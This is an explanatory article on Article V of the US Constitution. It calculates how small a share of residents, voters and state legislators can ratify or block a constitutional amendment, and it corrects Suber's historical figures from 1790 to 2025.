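# How small a share of Americans can ratify or block a constitutional amendment

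## How the Constitution is amended

An amendment to the United States Constitution takes effect when three quarters of the states ratify it, regardless of their populations. The 38 least populous states are enough to ratify an amendment, and they hold only about two fifths of the country's population.

The requirement that three quarters of the states ratify an amendment is easily misread as requiring roughly three quarters of the people. Peter Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College, admits in *Second Thoughts on Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments* that he made this mistake. He was living in Illinois during the last months of the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, a ban on sex discrimination that Illinois had not ratified. His research on the question became *Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments* (1987), which argues that amending the Constitution is harder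 for some groups than for others because of where their members live, not how many there are.

### Proposal and ratification

Under Article V of the Constitution, an amendment must be proposed and then ratified by the states.

Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote in both the House of Representatives and the Senate. This means two thirds of the members present, provided there is a quorum. In 1920, the Supreme Court rejected the stricter reading, which required two thirds of the entire membership (Matt Gehring, *United States Constitutional Amendment Process*, 2016). The President has no say, as the Court settled in 1798. A veto would make little difference anyway, since Congress needs the same two-thirds vote to override it.

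The states can also start the process. If two thirds of the state legislatures ask for a convention, Congress must call one, and the convention can propose amendments that Congress opposes. No such convention has ever been called. Congress proposed all 33 amendments that have gone to the states, according to Justia's *Proposing a Constitutional Amendment*, and the states ratified 27 of them.

Whichever body proposes an amendment, Congress chooses whether state legislatures or specially elected state conventions will ratify it. It has chosen the legislatures every time but one. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, sends the proposal to each governor, who submits it to the legislature. A state that ratifies sends back a certified copy of its decision. According to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, staff check that the documents appear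 to be in order and are signed, but do not judge whether the ratification is valid. Congress usually sets a deadline for ratification. It is unsettled whether a state can withdraw its ratification.

An amendment becomes law when the last necessary state ratifies it, even if the official certificate is dated later. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a man who transported liquor on 17 January 1920. Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol under the Eighteenth Amendment, was to begin one year after ratification. The last necessary state ratified on 16 January 1919, and the government proclaimed the amendment thirteen days later. The man's act would have been legal if the year had started with the proclamation, but the Court counted from the last ratification and ruled against him.

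Article V also bars any amendment from taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents.

### Where 34, 38 and 13 come from

Each state has one vote on ratification, so California's counts as much as Wyoming's. Two thirds of 50 is 33⅓, so it takes 34 legislatures to force Congress to call a convention. Three quarters of 50 is 37½, so it takes 38 states to ratify. Twelve states can refuse and still leave the 38 needed, so it takes 13 to block an amendment.

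With *N* states, ratification takes 3*N*/4 states, rounded up, and blocking takes *N*/4, rounded down, plus one. Among the thirteen original states, ratification would have taken ten and blocking four. When Prohibition was ratified, there were 48 states, so ratification took 36 and blocking would have taken 13.

The 13 states needed to block an amendment don't have to vote against it. A legislature that never takes up the amendment has the same effect as one that rejects it, as long as it doesn't act. *Article V*, by Michael Rappaport and David Strauss, adds that slightly more than a third of either the House or the Senate can also stop a proposal that starts in Congress. Rappaport and Strauss disagree about how much amendments matter (Strauss thinks most constitutional change happens without them, through courts, Congress and changing custom), but both describe the veto as belonging to a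 small minority of the country.

### Malapportionment

Malapportionment is a mismatch between a unit's share of the votes in a body and its share of the population. David Samuels and Richard Snyder measured it in the electoral systems of 78 countries in *The Value of a Vote* (2001).

Suppose a federation of 100 people has four provinces, one with 70 people and three with 10 each, and every province has one vote. If changing the federation's constitution requires three quarters of the provinces, the three small ones can pass a change with only 30 of the 100 people, and any two of them can block one with 20. If each province had 25 people instead, any three would hold 75 of the 100, so passing a change would require provinces with three quarters of the people. The required fraction of provinces is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because people are spread unevenly across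 the provinces in the first.

Unequal representation can affect an amendment both between states and, if a state draws legislative districts of unequal size, within them. Congress has chosen ratification by state conventions over legislatures only once, in 1933, when it wanted to repeal Prohibition. Rural districts tended to favor the ban and had more seats in many legislatures than their population warranted. Gerard Magliocca writes in *Article V Constitutional Conventions* that Congress used conventions so that those legislatures could not block repeal. An anti-Prohibition group, the Voluntary Committee of Lawyers, drafted a model law under which voters statewide chose between slates of delegates pledged for or against repeal. Many states adopted it, so the delegate election worked as a statewide referendum and left so little to debate that some conventions finished in less than an hour.

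It is debatable whether states would have to elect delegates that way again. Robert Natelson, a retired law professor, writes in the Heritage Foundation's *Amendments—Ratification Process* (2025) that courts want delegates elected from districts, not statewide. But he cites only one advisory opinion from Maine's justices, and many states in 1933 used the model law, under which delegates were elected statewide.

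Since 1964 the Supreme Court has required states to give their legislative districts roughly equal populations, so unequal representation within states matters much less than it did. Neither that requirement nor a statewide vote for convention delegates changes the unequal representation between states, because Wyoming's convention still casts one vote, the same as California's.

### Who decides for a state

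A state cannot let its voters overturn its legislature's ratification of a federal amendment. Ohio tried to do so in November 1918, when its voters amended the state constitution to give themselves a referendum whenever the legislature ratified one. The legislature ratified Prohibition two months later, and voters rejected it in November 1919, but their vote did not undo the ratification.

In *Hawke v. Smith* (1920) the Supreme Court held that Ohio's referendum on ratification had no force. Justice Day wrote that "legislatures" in Article V meant the same thing in 1787 as in 1920, the representative bodies that make a state's laws, and that the framers called for a popular vote explicitly when they wanted one, as they did for the House of Representatives. Ohio's side argued that a state's people can reserve a share of the lawmaking power to themselves, as Ohio's had done, and that ratification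 should be no different. Day answered that ratification is not lawmaking but only "the expression of the assent of the state", and that the power to give that assent comes from the federal Constitution, so a state's people cannot attach conditions to it. A second *Hawke v. Smith* decision, on 1 June 1920, applied the same rule to the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote.

Voters have since tried to get around the rule by pressuring legislators. In the 1990s, initiatives in several states would have printed a negative label on the ballot beside the name of any legislator who failed to support an amendment limiting terms in Congress. Courts struck down at least seven of them. A California initiative in the 1980s would have stopped legislators' pay until they asked for a convention on a balanced budget, but the state's highest court kept it off the ballot. An advisory vote may be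 lawful. Nevada held one on the Equal Rights Amendment in 1978, and Justice Rehnquist declined to stop it because legislators remained free to ignore the result.

Governors have no required part either, beyond passing the proposal along, and even that step seems unnecessary. Kentucky's legislature ratified the income tax amendment before its governor had delivered the papers, and the federal government still counted the ratification. The governor of Arkansas tried to veto his state's ratification of the same amendment, but the State Department's lawyers advised in 1913 that the veto had no legal effect, and the Secretary of State counted Arkansas too. Gehring writes only that a governor's approval is "likely not required", because no court has ruled on the question directly. Natelson goes further, reading *Hawke* and a 1922 case, *Leser v. Garnett*, as excluding the veto along with the referendum.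 Neither case was about a veto, so Gehring's wording is more exact, though Day's reasoning leads fairly directly to Natelson's conclusion.

Each state legislature can set the majority it requires to ratify an amendment. Unless its rules provide otherwise, each chamber ratifies by a simple majority of the members voting. In 1975 John Paul Stevens, a lower-court judge who later joined the Supreme Court, upheld an Illinois rule that required a three-fifths majority, reasoning that Article V lets each legislature decide how it will consent. As of 2016, Alabama, Colorado and Kansas also required more than a simple majority.

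States with two fifths of the people can ratify an amendment, but that share measures how many people the ratifying legislators represent, which may differ from how many agree with the amendment. In 1919, Ohio still counted as a ratifying state after its voters had rejected the amendment.

### What the framers saw

The delegates to the Philadelphia convention of 1787 barely discussed the three-quarters threshold. On 10 September Roger Sherman of Connecticut moved that no amendment should bind anyone until the states consented. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed requiring the consent of only two thirds of the states, but the delegates, who voted by state, rejected this six to five. He then proposed three quarters, and they agreed unanimously. Magliocca calls the choice inexplicable. Nine of the thirteen states were enough to adopt the Constitution, and its other supermajority rules all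 use two thirds. He guesses that the delegates, near the end of a long summer, did not think hard about it.

In *The Federalist 39*, written in January 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to accept the Constitution, James Madison sorted the Constitution's parts into national ones, which treat Americans as a single people, and federal ones, which treat them as members of separate states. A wholly national amending rule would let a majority of the people decide, and a wholly federal one would require every state to agree. Madison found Article V partly federal, because it works by "computing the proportion by States, not by citizens," and partly national, because fewer than all the states can bind the rest. He was classifying the rule here, not defending its numbers. He mainly compared it with the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which required all thirteen state legislatures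 to approve any amendment. Rhode Island, which he said had one sixtieth of the nation's people, could therefore block an amendment alone. Under Article V, blocking one took four states, which was a large step toward majority rule.

Alexander Hamilton attacked equal votes for states in *The Federalist 22*, published in December 1787. He was criticizing the Congress of the Confederation, where each state had one vote, not Article V. He named seven states, a majority of the thirteen, that together held less than a third of the people: New Hampshire, Rhode Island, New Jersey, Delaware, Georgia, South Carolina and Maryland. Adding New York and Connecticut made nine states, enough for the most important decisions, but still less than half the population. He argued that a majority of the states might therefore be "a small minority of the people of America", and he expected the larger states to revolt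 sooner or later against taking orders from such a minority.

Hamilton also denied that a higher threshold solves the problem, because requiring more than a majority gives the minority a veto. He imagined a foreign ally that wanted to keep the country in a war. The ally would have to bribe fewer people if peace needed two thirds of the votes than if it needed a bare majority. The same holds for Article V. Among 50 states with equal votes, blocking an amendment would take 25 under simple majority rule but takes only 13 under the three-quarters rule. Hamilton did not draw this parallel, and he had seconded Madison's draft of Article V three months before. He may have thought, reasonably, that changing a constitution should be harder than running a government, but his point about bribes still applies.

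Patrick Henry applied this kind of calculation to Article V in his speech to Virginia's ratifying convention on 5 June 1788. He observed that four small states could block any amendment, and that the four smallest held less than a tenth of the population. Because a bare majority in each of the four would be enough, he halved that figure and concluded that "one twentieth part of the American people" could prevent the removal of the worst grievances, according to the text reprinted by the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group. Henry wanted Virginia to reject the Constitution and deliberately chose the worst case, but his method was sound. He counted the people in the smallest states, taking only as many states as could stop an amendment, and then allowed for the nearly half of those people who might disagree.

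## The smallest share of residents who can ratify or block

Henry's method needs only a list of the states by population. The method is to rank the states from smallest to largest, add up their populations from the bottom until there are enough states, and divide by the population of the country. Stopping after 38 states gives the minimum ratifying share, the smallest share of US residents whose states can ratify an amendment. Stopping after 13 gives the minimum blocking share, the smallest share whose states can prevent ratification. Any 13 states make a blocking set, but the 13 smallest have the fewest people.

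### The count for July 2025

The state populations here come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026), which gives a U.S. population of 341,784,857 on 1 July 2025. That total includes the 50 states and the District of Columbia, but not Puerto Rico or the other territories.

| Rank from the bottom | State | Residents | Running total | Share of US residents |
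|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wyoming | 588,753 | 588,753 | 0.17% |
| 2 | Vermont | 644,663 | 1,233,416 | 0.36% |
| 3 | Alaska | 737,270 | 1,970,686 | 0.58% |
| 4 | North Dakota | 799,358 | 2,770,044 | 0.81% |
| 5 | South Dakota | 935,094 | 3,705,138 | 1.08% |
| 6 | Delaware | 1,059,952 | 4,765,090 | 1.39% |
| 7 | Rhode Island | 1,114,521 | 5,879,611 | 1.72% |
| 8 | Montana | 1,144,694 | 7,024,305 | 2.06% |
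| 9 | Maine | 1,414,874 | 8,439,179 | 2.47% |
| 10 | New Hampshire | 1,415,342 | 9,854,521 | 2.88% |
| 11 | Hawaii | 1,432,820 | 11,287,341 | 3.30% |
| 12 | West Virginia | 1,766,147 | 13,053,488 | 3.82% |
| 13 | Nebraska | 2,018,006 | 15,071,494 | 4.41% |

The minimum blocking share is therefore 4.4%. The 13 states together have about 15.1 million people, fewer than New York State, which has 20.0 million people but only one vote on ratification.

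The smallest share of residents whose states can ratify an amendment is 40.3%, the share living in the 38 least populous states. The 12 largest states (California, Texas, Florida, New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois, Ohio, Georgia, North Carolina, Michigan, New Jersey and Virginia) hold 203,266,080 people. Subtracting them and the District of Columbia's 693,645 residents from the national total leaves 137,825,132 people in the other 38 states.

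If every state had the same population, any 38 of them would hold 76% of the people in the states, and any 13 would hold 26%. The actual minimum share needed to ratify is a little more than half of that 76%, and the actual minimum needed to block is about a sixth of that 26%. Unequal populations help blockers more because the 13 smallest states are all very small, while even the 38 smallest include some fairly big ones, up to Washington with its 8.0 million people.

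Both figures are extremes. Of the about 355 billion possible groups of 13 states out of 50, only one holds as little as 4.4% of the people in the states. The average group holds 26%, however unequal the states' populations are.

### How many people can lose

The 37 largest states hold 95.4% of US residents. If all of them ratified an amendment and the other 13 did nothing, it would fail. (The missing 0.2% is the District of Columbia, which has more residents than Wyoming or Vermont but no vote on amendments.)

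A majority can also fail to stop an amendment. The nine largest states hold 51.1% of the country's people and the 12 largest hold 59.5%, but blocking an amendment takes 13 states. Adding Wyoming to the 12 would be enough, although it has less than 0.2% of the population.

These percentages count residents, not supporters, and far fewer supporters could be enough, as Henry saw when he halved his figure.

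### New California

Suber imagined three quarters of all Americans moving to California, which then renamed itself New California. The other 49 states could ratify an amendment that New California opposed or block one that it wanted. Its citizens would gain nothing by agreeing unanimously or persuading more Americans to join them, because New California would have one vote out of 50 even with 99.99% of the population.

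Article V therefore sets no lower limit on either minimum share. The minimum ratifying share is 40% because of where Americans live, and Article V would work the same way if the figure were 4% or 0.4%.

Suber thought that something like New California already existed. In 1980 the 20 most populous states held three quarters of the population, but their 20 votes were far short of the 38 needed to ratify. It still takes 20 states to reach that share. But the comparison is a little unfair to Article V, because 20 states can block any amendment, while the imaginary New California can't block anything. The people of the large states can't ratify an amendment by themselves, but they can block one if at least 13 states are on their side.

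Suber also distinguished two ways a minority could amend the Constitution. State legislators might vote against the wishes of the people they represent, which he called the republican type of minority amendment. Or legislators might represent their people perfectly, but the ratifying states might contain fewer than half of all Americans, which he called the federalist type. The minimum ratifying share measures only the federalist type, so electing better or more obedient legislators would not change it.

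Suber expressed the inequality between individuals in what he called units of voice. A resident's share of the state's single vote is one divided by the state's population. If a Californian has one unit, then on the 2025 figures a Texan has 1.2, a Virginian 4.4, a Nebraskan 19.5, and a resident of Wyoming about 67. In 1980 the largest gap was between California and Alaska, which Suber put at 59 to 1. In 1790 it was between Virginia and Delaware, at nearly 12 to 1 by his count, or nearly 14 to 1 if Virginia includes Kentucky and what is now West Virginia, as it did then. The same ratios apply in the Senate, where every state has two members. They don't measure the chance that one person decides the outcome, which is minute in Wyoming too.

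Some groups lose more influence than others. Suber imagined two groups of the same size, the Evens, who live in the large states in the same proportion as everyone else, and the Unevens, who are more likely than average to live there. Both lose influence, since most Americans live in the large states, but the Unevens lose more. Women are close to Evens. Using figures from around 1980, Suber counted Black and Hispanic Americans, union members, welfare recipients and people below the poverty line among the Unevens. He expected the rules to favor amendments that appealed to rural, western and white voters, such as a balanced budget, school prayer and a ban on most abortions. In notes he added in 1999, Suber warned against concluding that the rules favor conservatives as such, because they favor whoever lives in the less populated states, and the politics of those states can change.

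### Checking the historical figures

Others made similar calculations before Suber. He credits Joseph Long, who observed in 1915 that the 12 most populous of the 48 states held more than half the population. In the 1910 census, those 12 held 55% of the states' population, leaving 45% in the 36 states that could ratify. In 1963 Charles Black, also using census figures, put the share that could amend the Constitution at 40%. Suber was the first to do the calculation for every census, covering all 20 from 1790 to 1980.

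He found that states with 13.32% of the population could block an amendment in 1790, and that the figure had never been that high since. States with less than half the population could first ratify an amendment in 1820, when the minimum share needed was 49.6%. By his count, this stopped being possible in 1840, became possible again in 1850 and has remained so. The minimum share needed to ratify stayed between 46% and 49% until the twentieth century, then fell to 39.8% in 1970. For 1980, his table *Relative Strength of Voice of Citizens of the Various States* gives 41.12% to ratify and 4.34% to block.

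Suber copied the census figures from books in pencil and added them on a hand calculator. He wrote in 1999 that there were "probably errors in the appendices" and asked someone to download the data and check. His figures for recent decades are largely accurate. Recalculating 1980 again gives 41.12% and 4.34%, and recalculating 1970 gives 39.9%. Several early figures need correcting because he left out states that joined in a census year and he used modern state borders.

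The 1790 figure omits Rhode Island, which ratified the Constitution in May of that year. Suber had to add Rhode Island to his 1790 total in another appendix table, *The Possibility of Federalist Minority Amendment* (1987), to get the population eligible to vote on the Eleventh Amendment. The four smallest of the other 12 states, Delaware, Georgia, New Hampshire and New Jersey, together give exactly 13.32%. Replacing New Jersey with Rhode Island, and counting Virginia and Massachusetts at their size at the time, gives a minimum blocking share of 9.3%, so Henry was right when he estimated, two years before the census, that it was less than a tenth.

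The 1820 figure has the same problem with Maine, which became a state in March 1820, a few months before the census. Suber's 49.6% leaves Maine out, and including it raises the share to 51.2%.

Changes in state borders also affect the figures. Suber counted Massachusetts without Maine, which belonged to it until 1820, and Virginia without West Virginia, which belonged to it until the Civil War. This understated the populations of two of the largest states and so overstated the share held by the small ones. With the borders of the time, the 12 smallest of the 16 states held 49.4% of the people in 1800, so a minority could have ratified an amendment twenty years earlier than Suber thought. The figure then rose to 51.0% in 1810 and was 50.5% in 1820 (lower than 51.2% because Virginia here includes West Virginia). It has been below half at every census since 1830, including 49.5% in 1840, when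 Suber found that the majority had briefly recovered its power.

None of this weakens Suber's argument. If anything, it shows that a minority became able to amend the Constitution while the framers' generation was still alive, which Suber believed could not have happened.

The table below gives the corrected series. Like Suber, it counts only people who live in states, so the 2025 figures differ slightly from those above, which include the District of Columbia in the total. The populations from 1990 to 2020 are the census counts, which also appear in Iowa State University's *Decennial Census Population Counts for States*. The last row uses the state projections in the University of Virginia's *UVA report* on slowing population growth.

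| Year | States | Needed to ratify | Minimum ratifying share | Needed to block | Minimum blocking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 13 | 10 | 54.5% | 4 | 9.3% |
| 1800 | 16 | 12 | 49.4% | 5 | 10.6% |
| 1810 | 17 | 13 | 51.0% | 5 | 11.5% |
| 1820 | 23 | 18 | 50.5% | 6 | 5.9% |
| 1830 | 24 | 18 | 46.2% | 7 | 8.6% |
| 1840 | 26 | 20 | 49.5% | 7 | 8.2% |
| 1900 | 45 | 34 | 45.2% | 12 | 4.4% |
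| 1950 | 48 | 36 | 41.2% | 13 | 4.7% |
| 1960 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.1% |
| 1970 | 50 | 38 | 39.9% | 13 | 4.1% |
| 1980 | 50 | 38 | 41.1% | 13 | 4.3% |
| 1990 | 50 | 38 | 40.3% | 13 | 4.4% |
| 2000 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.5% |
| 2010 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.5% |
| 2020 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 40.4% | 13 | 4.4% |
| 2050 (projected) | 50 | 38 | 40.2% | 13 | 4.2% |

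The minimum blocking share roughly halved between 1810 and 1820 because Congress admitted six new states in those years, most of them thinly settled. Illinois, Mississippi, Alabama and Indiana all joined Delaware and Rhode Island in the smallest blocking set. The share also fell, though by less, when Alaska and Hawaii became states in 1959. The number of states needed to block stayed at 13, so the two new states replaced New Mexico and Arizona in the set.

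### Why the shares stopped falling

The smallest shares of residents who can ratify or block an amendment have barely changed since 1960, while the population has nearly doubled. In 1980, nine states had half the country's residents and 20 had three quarters, as they do now. Suber wrote of a "shrinking minority" that could amend the Constitution, though he noted that the 1980 census might mark a change in that trend.

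Growth in some large states has offset relative decline in others. Between 1980 and 2025, California, Texas and Florida rose from 21.0% to 27.7% of US residents, while New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois, Ohio and Michigan fell from 26.9% to 19.8%. Whether this shift came from migration between the two groups or faster growth in the first makes no difference under Article V. Georgia and Virginia replaced Massachusetts and Indiana among the 12 largest states.

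The smallest blocking set has changed a little more, with West Virginia and Nebraska replacing Idaho and Nevada since 1980. In 1980 it consisted of today's 11 smallest states, from Wyoming up to Hawaii, plus Idaho and Nevada. Nevada, whose population has quadrupled, left during the 1990s, and Nebraska took its place. By 2020 West Virginia had shrunk enough to replace Nebraska. Idaho's population then overtook Nebraska's between July 2024 and July 2025, so Nebraska returned in Idaho's place.

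The latest of these changes rests on a gap of 11,727 people between Idaho and Nebraska, which a revision of the estimates could easily reverse. Using Idaho instead of Nebraska would raise the minimum blocking share by only about three thousandths of a percentage point, but it could matter to a campaign because the two states have different legislatures.

The shares change little in the projections for 2050. The 38 smallest states would hold 40.1% of all US residents, including those in the District of Columbia, and the 13 smallest would hold 4.1%. New Mexico, which is projected to lose people, would replace Nebraska in the smallest blocking set. Texas would pass California as the largest state, and Washington would replace Virginia among the 12 largest.

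The university's Weldon Cooper Center made the projections with the Hamilton–Perry method, which compares the size of an age group at one date with its size when it was ten years younger and assumes that the ratio will hold in later decades. The projections therefore rely on the combined effect of recent births, deaths and migration continuing, without separate assumptions about each. The center's *National Population Projections* (2026) describes the results as indicative trends, not precise forecasts. An earlier edition projected a national population of 379 million in 2040, and the new figures come to about 363 million.

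An error of 16 million in the national total would matter less here than for most purposes, because both shares depend only on the relative sizes of the states. If every state's projection were 5% too high, both shares would still be exactly right. For the shares to change much, people would have to move between large and small states in numbers that have no recent precedent.

### Who counts as the population

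All of these figures depend on whom the population includes, and there are several defensible choices. For 2025 they make little difference.

Leaving out the District of Columbia raises the minimum ratifying share from 40.3% to 40.4%. Its residents could be left out because they have no part in ratification, or counted because an amendment binds them too. The second reason also applies to Puerto Rico, and adding its 3.2 million people lowers the ratifying share from 40.3% to 40.0%. The minimum blocking share rounds to 4.4% in every case.

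Children can't vote, so adults may be a better base for questions about political support. The Census Bureau estimates that there are 269,763,509 people aged 18 and over. Ranking states by adult population instead of total population gives the same 13 smallest states, with 4.5% of all adults, and the same 38 smallest, with 40.2%. The blocking share goes up slightly because several of the 13 states have relatively old populations. Adults make up about 83% of the population in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont, compared with 76% in Texas.

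Counting only citizens would raise both shares somewhat, because noncitizens live disproportionately in large states such as California, Texas, Florida and New York. If a tenth of all residents were noncitizens, which is more than the true proportion, and all of them lived in the 12 largest states, the 13 smallest states would hold 4.9% of citizens and the 38 smallest would hold 44.8%. The real figures must be lower, so states with a minority of citizens could still ratify an amendment, and states with fewer than one in twenty citizens could block one.

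The choice matters more for the early censuses, when most residents could not vote and nearly a fifth were enslaved. Evans addresses the same problem for Senate votes in *Online Supplementary Appendix to accompany “Senate Countermajoritarianism”*. If we count only free people in 1790, the minimum blocking share rises from 9.3% to 10.1%, which makes Henry's "less than a tenth" slightly too low. The same count for 1800 lowers the minimum ratifying share from 49.4% to 47.6%, because slaves were a fifth of the people in the 12 smallest states but about a seventh in the four largest. Virginia had more slaves than any other state, but the other three large states, Pennsylvania, New York and Massachusetts, had few or none.

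## The smallest share of voters and legislators

A state acts through its legislators, who can win office with the votes of only some of its people. The share of Americans who have to agree is therefore much smaller than the 4.4% or 40.3% who live in the smallest states.

### Imperfect representation

Suber traced the federalist type of minority amendment to unequal state populations and the republican type to imperfect representation within states. He considered representation perfect only if a state's vote to ratify reflected unanimous support in the state and a vote against reflected unanimous opposition. A legislature that faithfully follows 51% of its people is therefore imperfect, and any reduction below 4.4% or 40.3% belongs to the republican type.

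The republican type worried Suber much less. He argued that the framers knew representatives might ignore the people and accepted that risk, but almost certainly didn't foresee the federalist type. Legislators also have reasons not to ignore the people, since they want to be reelected, need their colleagues' cooperation later and have some sense of professionalism. The people of small states have no such reasons to defer to the people of large ones. Suber thought critics who warned of mass betrayal by legislators were "easily cast as cranks".

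His argument works for legislators who defy their own districts, but not for a legislature that acts against most of the state's people while every member does what their district wants. Ordinary elections can produce such a legislature.

### Nested majorities

Suppose a state has 25 voters in five equal districts. Each district elects one legislator, who votes on an amendment as most of the district's voters wish. If three voters in each of three districts support the amendment and everyone else opposes it, three of the five legislators vote for it and the state ratifies, even though nine voters support it and 16 oppose it. The supporters win three districts by one vote each, while ten of the opponents live in the other two districts, where six would have been enough to win.

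This is a nested majority, meaning a majority of districts, each won by a majority of its voters. With *k* districts of *n* voters each, both odd, the smallest winning group has (*k* + 1)/2 × (*n* + 1)/2 members. That is 36% of the voters in the example and 25.5% with 101 districts of 101 voters. The share approaches 25% as the numbers grow. The political scientist Nicholas Miller derives the formula in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College* (2011) and finds the same rule mentioned in passing as early as 1942.

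Opponents of an amendment have an extra advantage in every state except Nebraska, because both chambers must ratify and opponents need to win only one. If that chamber has an even number of seats, exactly half may be enough, because a tied vote normally fails. Nine of the 13 least populous states have at least one such chamber. In the other four (Delaware, Maine, Hawaii and Nebraska), opponents need a majority, but this makes almost no difference to the total.

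Applied to the July 2025 populations, with two candidates in every race and turnout equal everywhere, nested majorities give these minimums:

| Who must agree | To block | To ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the smallest states | 4.4% (15.1 million) | 40.3% (137.8 million) |
| A bare majority in each state | 2.2% (7.5 million) | 20.2% (68.9 million) |
| A bare majority in half of each state's districts | 1.1% (3.8 million) | 10.1% (34.5 million) |

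The middle row fits a state convention whose delegates run statewide, as many did in 1933. The bottom row fits legislatures.

The 10.1% minimum for ratifying assumes that the same quarter of a state's voters can win both chambers of its legislature. They can in Arizona, Idaho, New Jersey and Washington, where each district elects one senator and two representatives. Where the two chambers' districts cut across each other, supporters may need one quarter of the voters for the Senate and a partly different quarter for the House. Even if the two quarters don't overlap at all, they make up only half the voters, so the true minimum is between 10.1% and 20.2%. Blocking an amendment takes only one chamber, so the 1.1% minimum for blocking doesn't change.

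A third candidate lowers the figures further. If three candidates split every district almost evenly, a candidate can win with a little over a third of the vote, and the minimum needed to block an amendment drops from 1.1% to about 0.7%.

### Turnout

These percentages assume that every resident votes, which is not true in any state. If half the residents of every district vote, blocking an amendment takes at least about 1.9 million votes, or 0.55% of the country's residents, and ratifying one takes at least about 17.2 million, or 5.0%. The figures are still 1.1% and 10.1% of the votes cast, because both the votes needed and the total votes are halved.

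Unequal turnout can reduce the number of voters needed, because a legislator represents a district however few people vote there. The smallest winning group would come from the districts with the lowest turnout. The Mathematics Democracy Institute's *Electoral College* gives an extreme example, an imaginary presidential election among four states. One voter turns out in each of two states, everyone votes in the other two, and the candidate with two votes wins. The same could happen in a legislature. The number of voters needed therefore has a mathematical lower limit only for a given pattern of turnout.

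### Scalia's "less than 2 percent"

Asked in 2013 whether the Constitution had flaws, Justice Antonin Scalia said that the one provision he would amend was the amendment provision. He had once worked out that "something like less than 2 percent of the population" could prevent an amendment, and he repeated the figure in April 2014 at the National Press Club, where he said, "It ought to be hard, but not that hard." *Scalia and Ginsburg on Amending the Constitution* (Blackman 2014) reproduces both remarks.

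Scalia described his method as taking the smallest number needed for a majority in the least populous states. Patrick Henry used the same method in 1788, and it corresponds to the middle row of the table. But on the 2010 census, the method gives 2.2% of the national population, which is half the population of the 13 smallest states, and no census since 1960 gives a figure below 2%.

Either of two small slips could explain Scalia's figure. He may have rounded a quarter of 50 states, 12½, down to 12, although 12 states can't block an amendment. Half the population of the 12 smallest states was 1.9% of the national population in 2010. Or he may have counted only adults in the small states and divided by the whole population, including children, which gives about 1.8% on the 2025 figures. The first slip seems more likely because it is so easy to make.

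His conclusion is nevertheless true. Once districts come into the calculation, 1.1% is enough.

### The same puzzle for the presidency

Mathematicians have worked on a similar problem since at least 1961, when George Pólya asked how small a share of the popular vote could elect a president. Each state has as many electoral votes as it has members of Congress, the District of Columbia has three, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538. In nearly every state, the winner takes all of the state's electoral votes. A candidate can therefore win with the fewest popular votes by getting a bare majority in states that total 270 electoral votes and no votes anywhere else. Small states take fewer popular votes to win per electoral vote, because every state gets two electoral votes for its senators, whatever its population.

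Pólya assumed that the votes cast in each state are proportional to its seats in the House of Representatives. With the electoral votes used from 2012 to 2020, 39 states and the District of Columbia can supply exactly the 270 needed to win while holding 43.6% of House seats, counting the District as one seat. A candidate who won a bare majority in each of them, and no votes elsewhere, would become president with about 21.8% of the national vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *Presidential Elections, Challenges of the Years* gives the same answer to a 1996 version of the puzzle, in which a candidate wins 39 small states and the District with under 22% of the vote.

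*How Low Can the Popular Vote Go* (Chartier, Danielson and colleagues, 2020) replaced Pólya's assumption with the votes actually cast. It also allowed for split electoral votes in Maine and Nebraska, and used linear programming, a method for finding the lowest possible total under a set of constraints. The minimum share of the popular vote was just over 21% in 2012 and 2016 and 22% in 2008, and only one combination of states achieved it in each year. The full title of Charles Wessell's 2012 article *270* gives a lower figure, 17.56%. Chartier and colleagues report that Wessell shared Pólya's assumption, but that assumption alone can't produce 17.56% in a race between two candidates.

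If a single statewide majority decides for each state, the minimum share needed to ratify an amendment is 20.2%, close to the 21% or 22% needed to elect a president. Nearly the same states are involved in both cases. Ratification by legislatures can take as little as 10.1%, because legislatures add another layer of districts.

Presidential elections and amendments differ most in how many voters it takes to block them. To stop a rival from reaching 270 electoral votes, a candidate needs at least 269, which takes about as many voters as winning the presidency, whereas blocking an amendment takes about a ninth as many voters as ratifying it.

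### Counting legislators

Only legislators vote on an amendment, though voters elect them. Critics of Article V have long tried to count how many legislators it takes to pass one. Senator Henry Ashurst of Arizona told the Senate in 1919 that "4,500 men, if they saw fit, could Prussianize the Republic". In a 1929 law review article, Finis Garrett couldn't get the number much below 4,000. A year later Selden Bacon put it at 1,300. Suber, who collected these estimates, supposed it took 2,000 in 1987, including the members of Congress who propose the amendment.

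The National Conference of State Legislatures' *2025 State & Legislative Partisan Composition* (2025) lists 7,386 state legislative seats, 1,973 of them in state senates (including Nebraska's single chamber). Ballotpedia's *State legislative elections, 2026* has the same total.

Ratifying by a bare majority of the full membership takes 25 legislators in Nebraska, 32 in Alaska or Delaware, and 214 in New Hampshire, whose House has 400 members. The 38 states with the lowest numbers need 2,430 legislators in total, about seven for every million Americans. Suber's guess was therefore too low, even without counting Congress.

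Bacon's figure of 1,300 is harder to dismiss, because Bacon may have counted the votes needed when attendance is at its lowest. Some chambers ratify by a majority of the members present, and a chamber can usually do business with just over half its members there. If every chamber in those 38 states met with the fewest members allowed under a majority quorum, and a bare majority of those present voted yes, 1,271 legislators could ratify an amendment. Some states don't allow this, because legislatures such as Michigan's and Nevada's require a majority of all elected members.

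Blocking takes far fewer people. Opponents need half of one chamber, or one more than half if it has an odd number of seats, and the senate is always the smaller chamber. These are the cheapest 13 senates by this measure:

| State senate | Seats | Senators needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 20 | 10 |
| Delaware | 21 | 11 |
| Nevada | 21 | 11 |
| New Hampshire | 24 | 12 |
| Hawaii | 25 | 13 |
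| Utah | 29 | 15 |
| Arizona | 30 | 15 |
| Oregon | 30 | 15 |
| Vermont | 30 | 15 |
| Texas | 31 | 16 |
| Wyoming | 31 | 16 |
| Any two of Ohio, Tennessee, Wisconsin, Missouri and West Virginia | 33 or 34 | 17 each |
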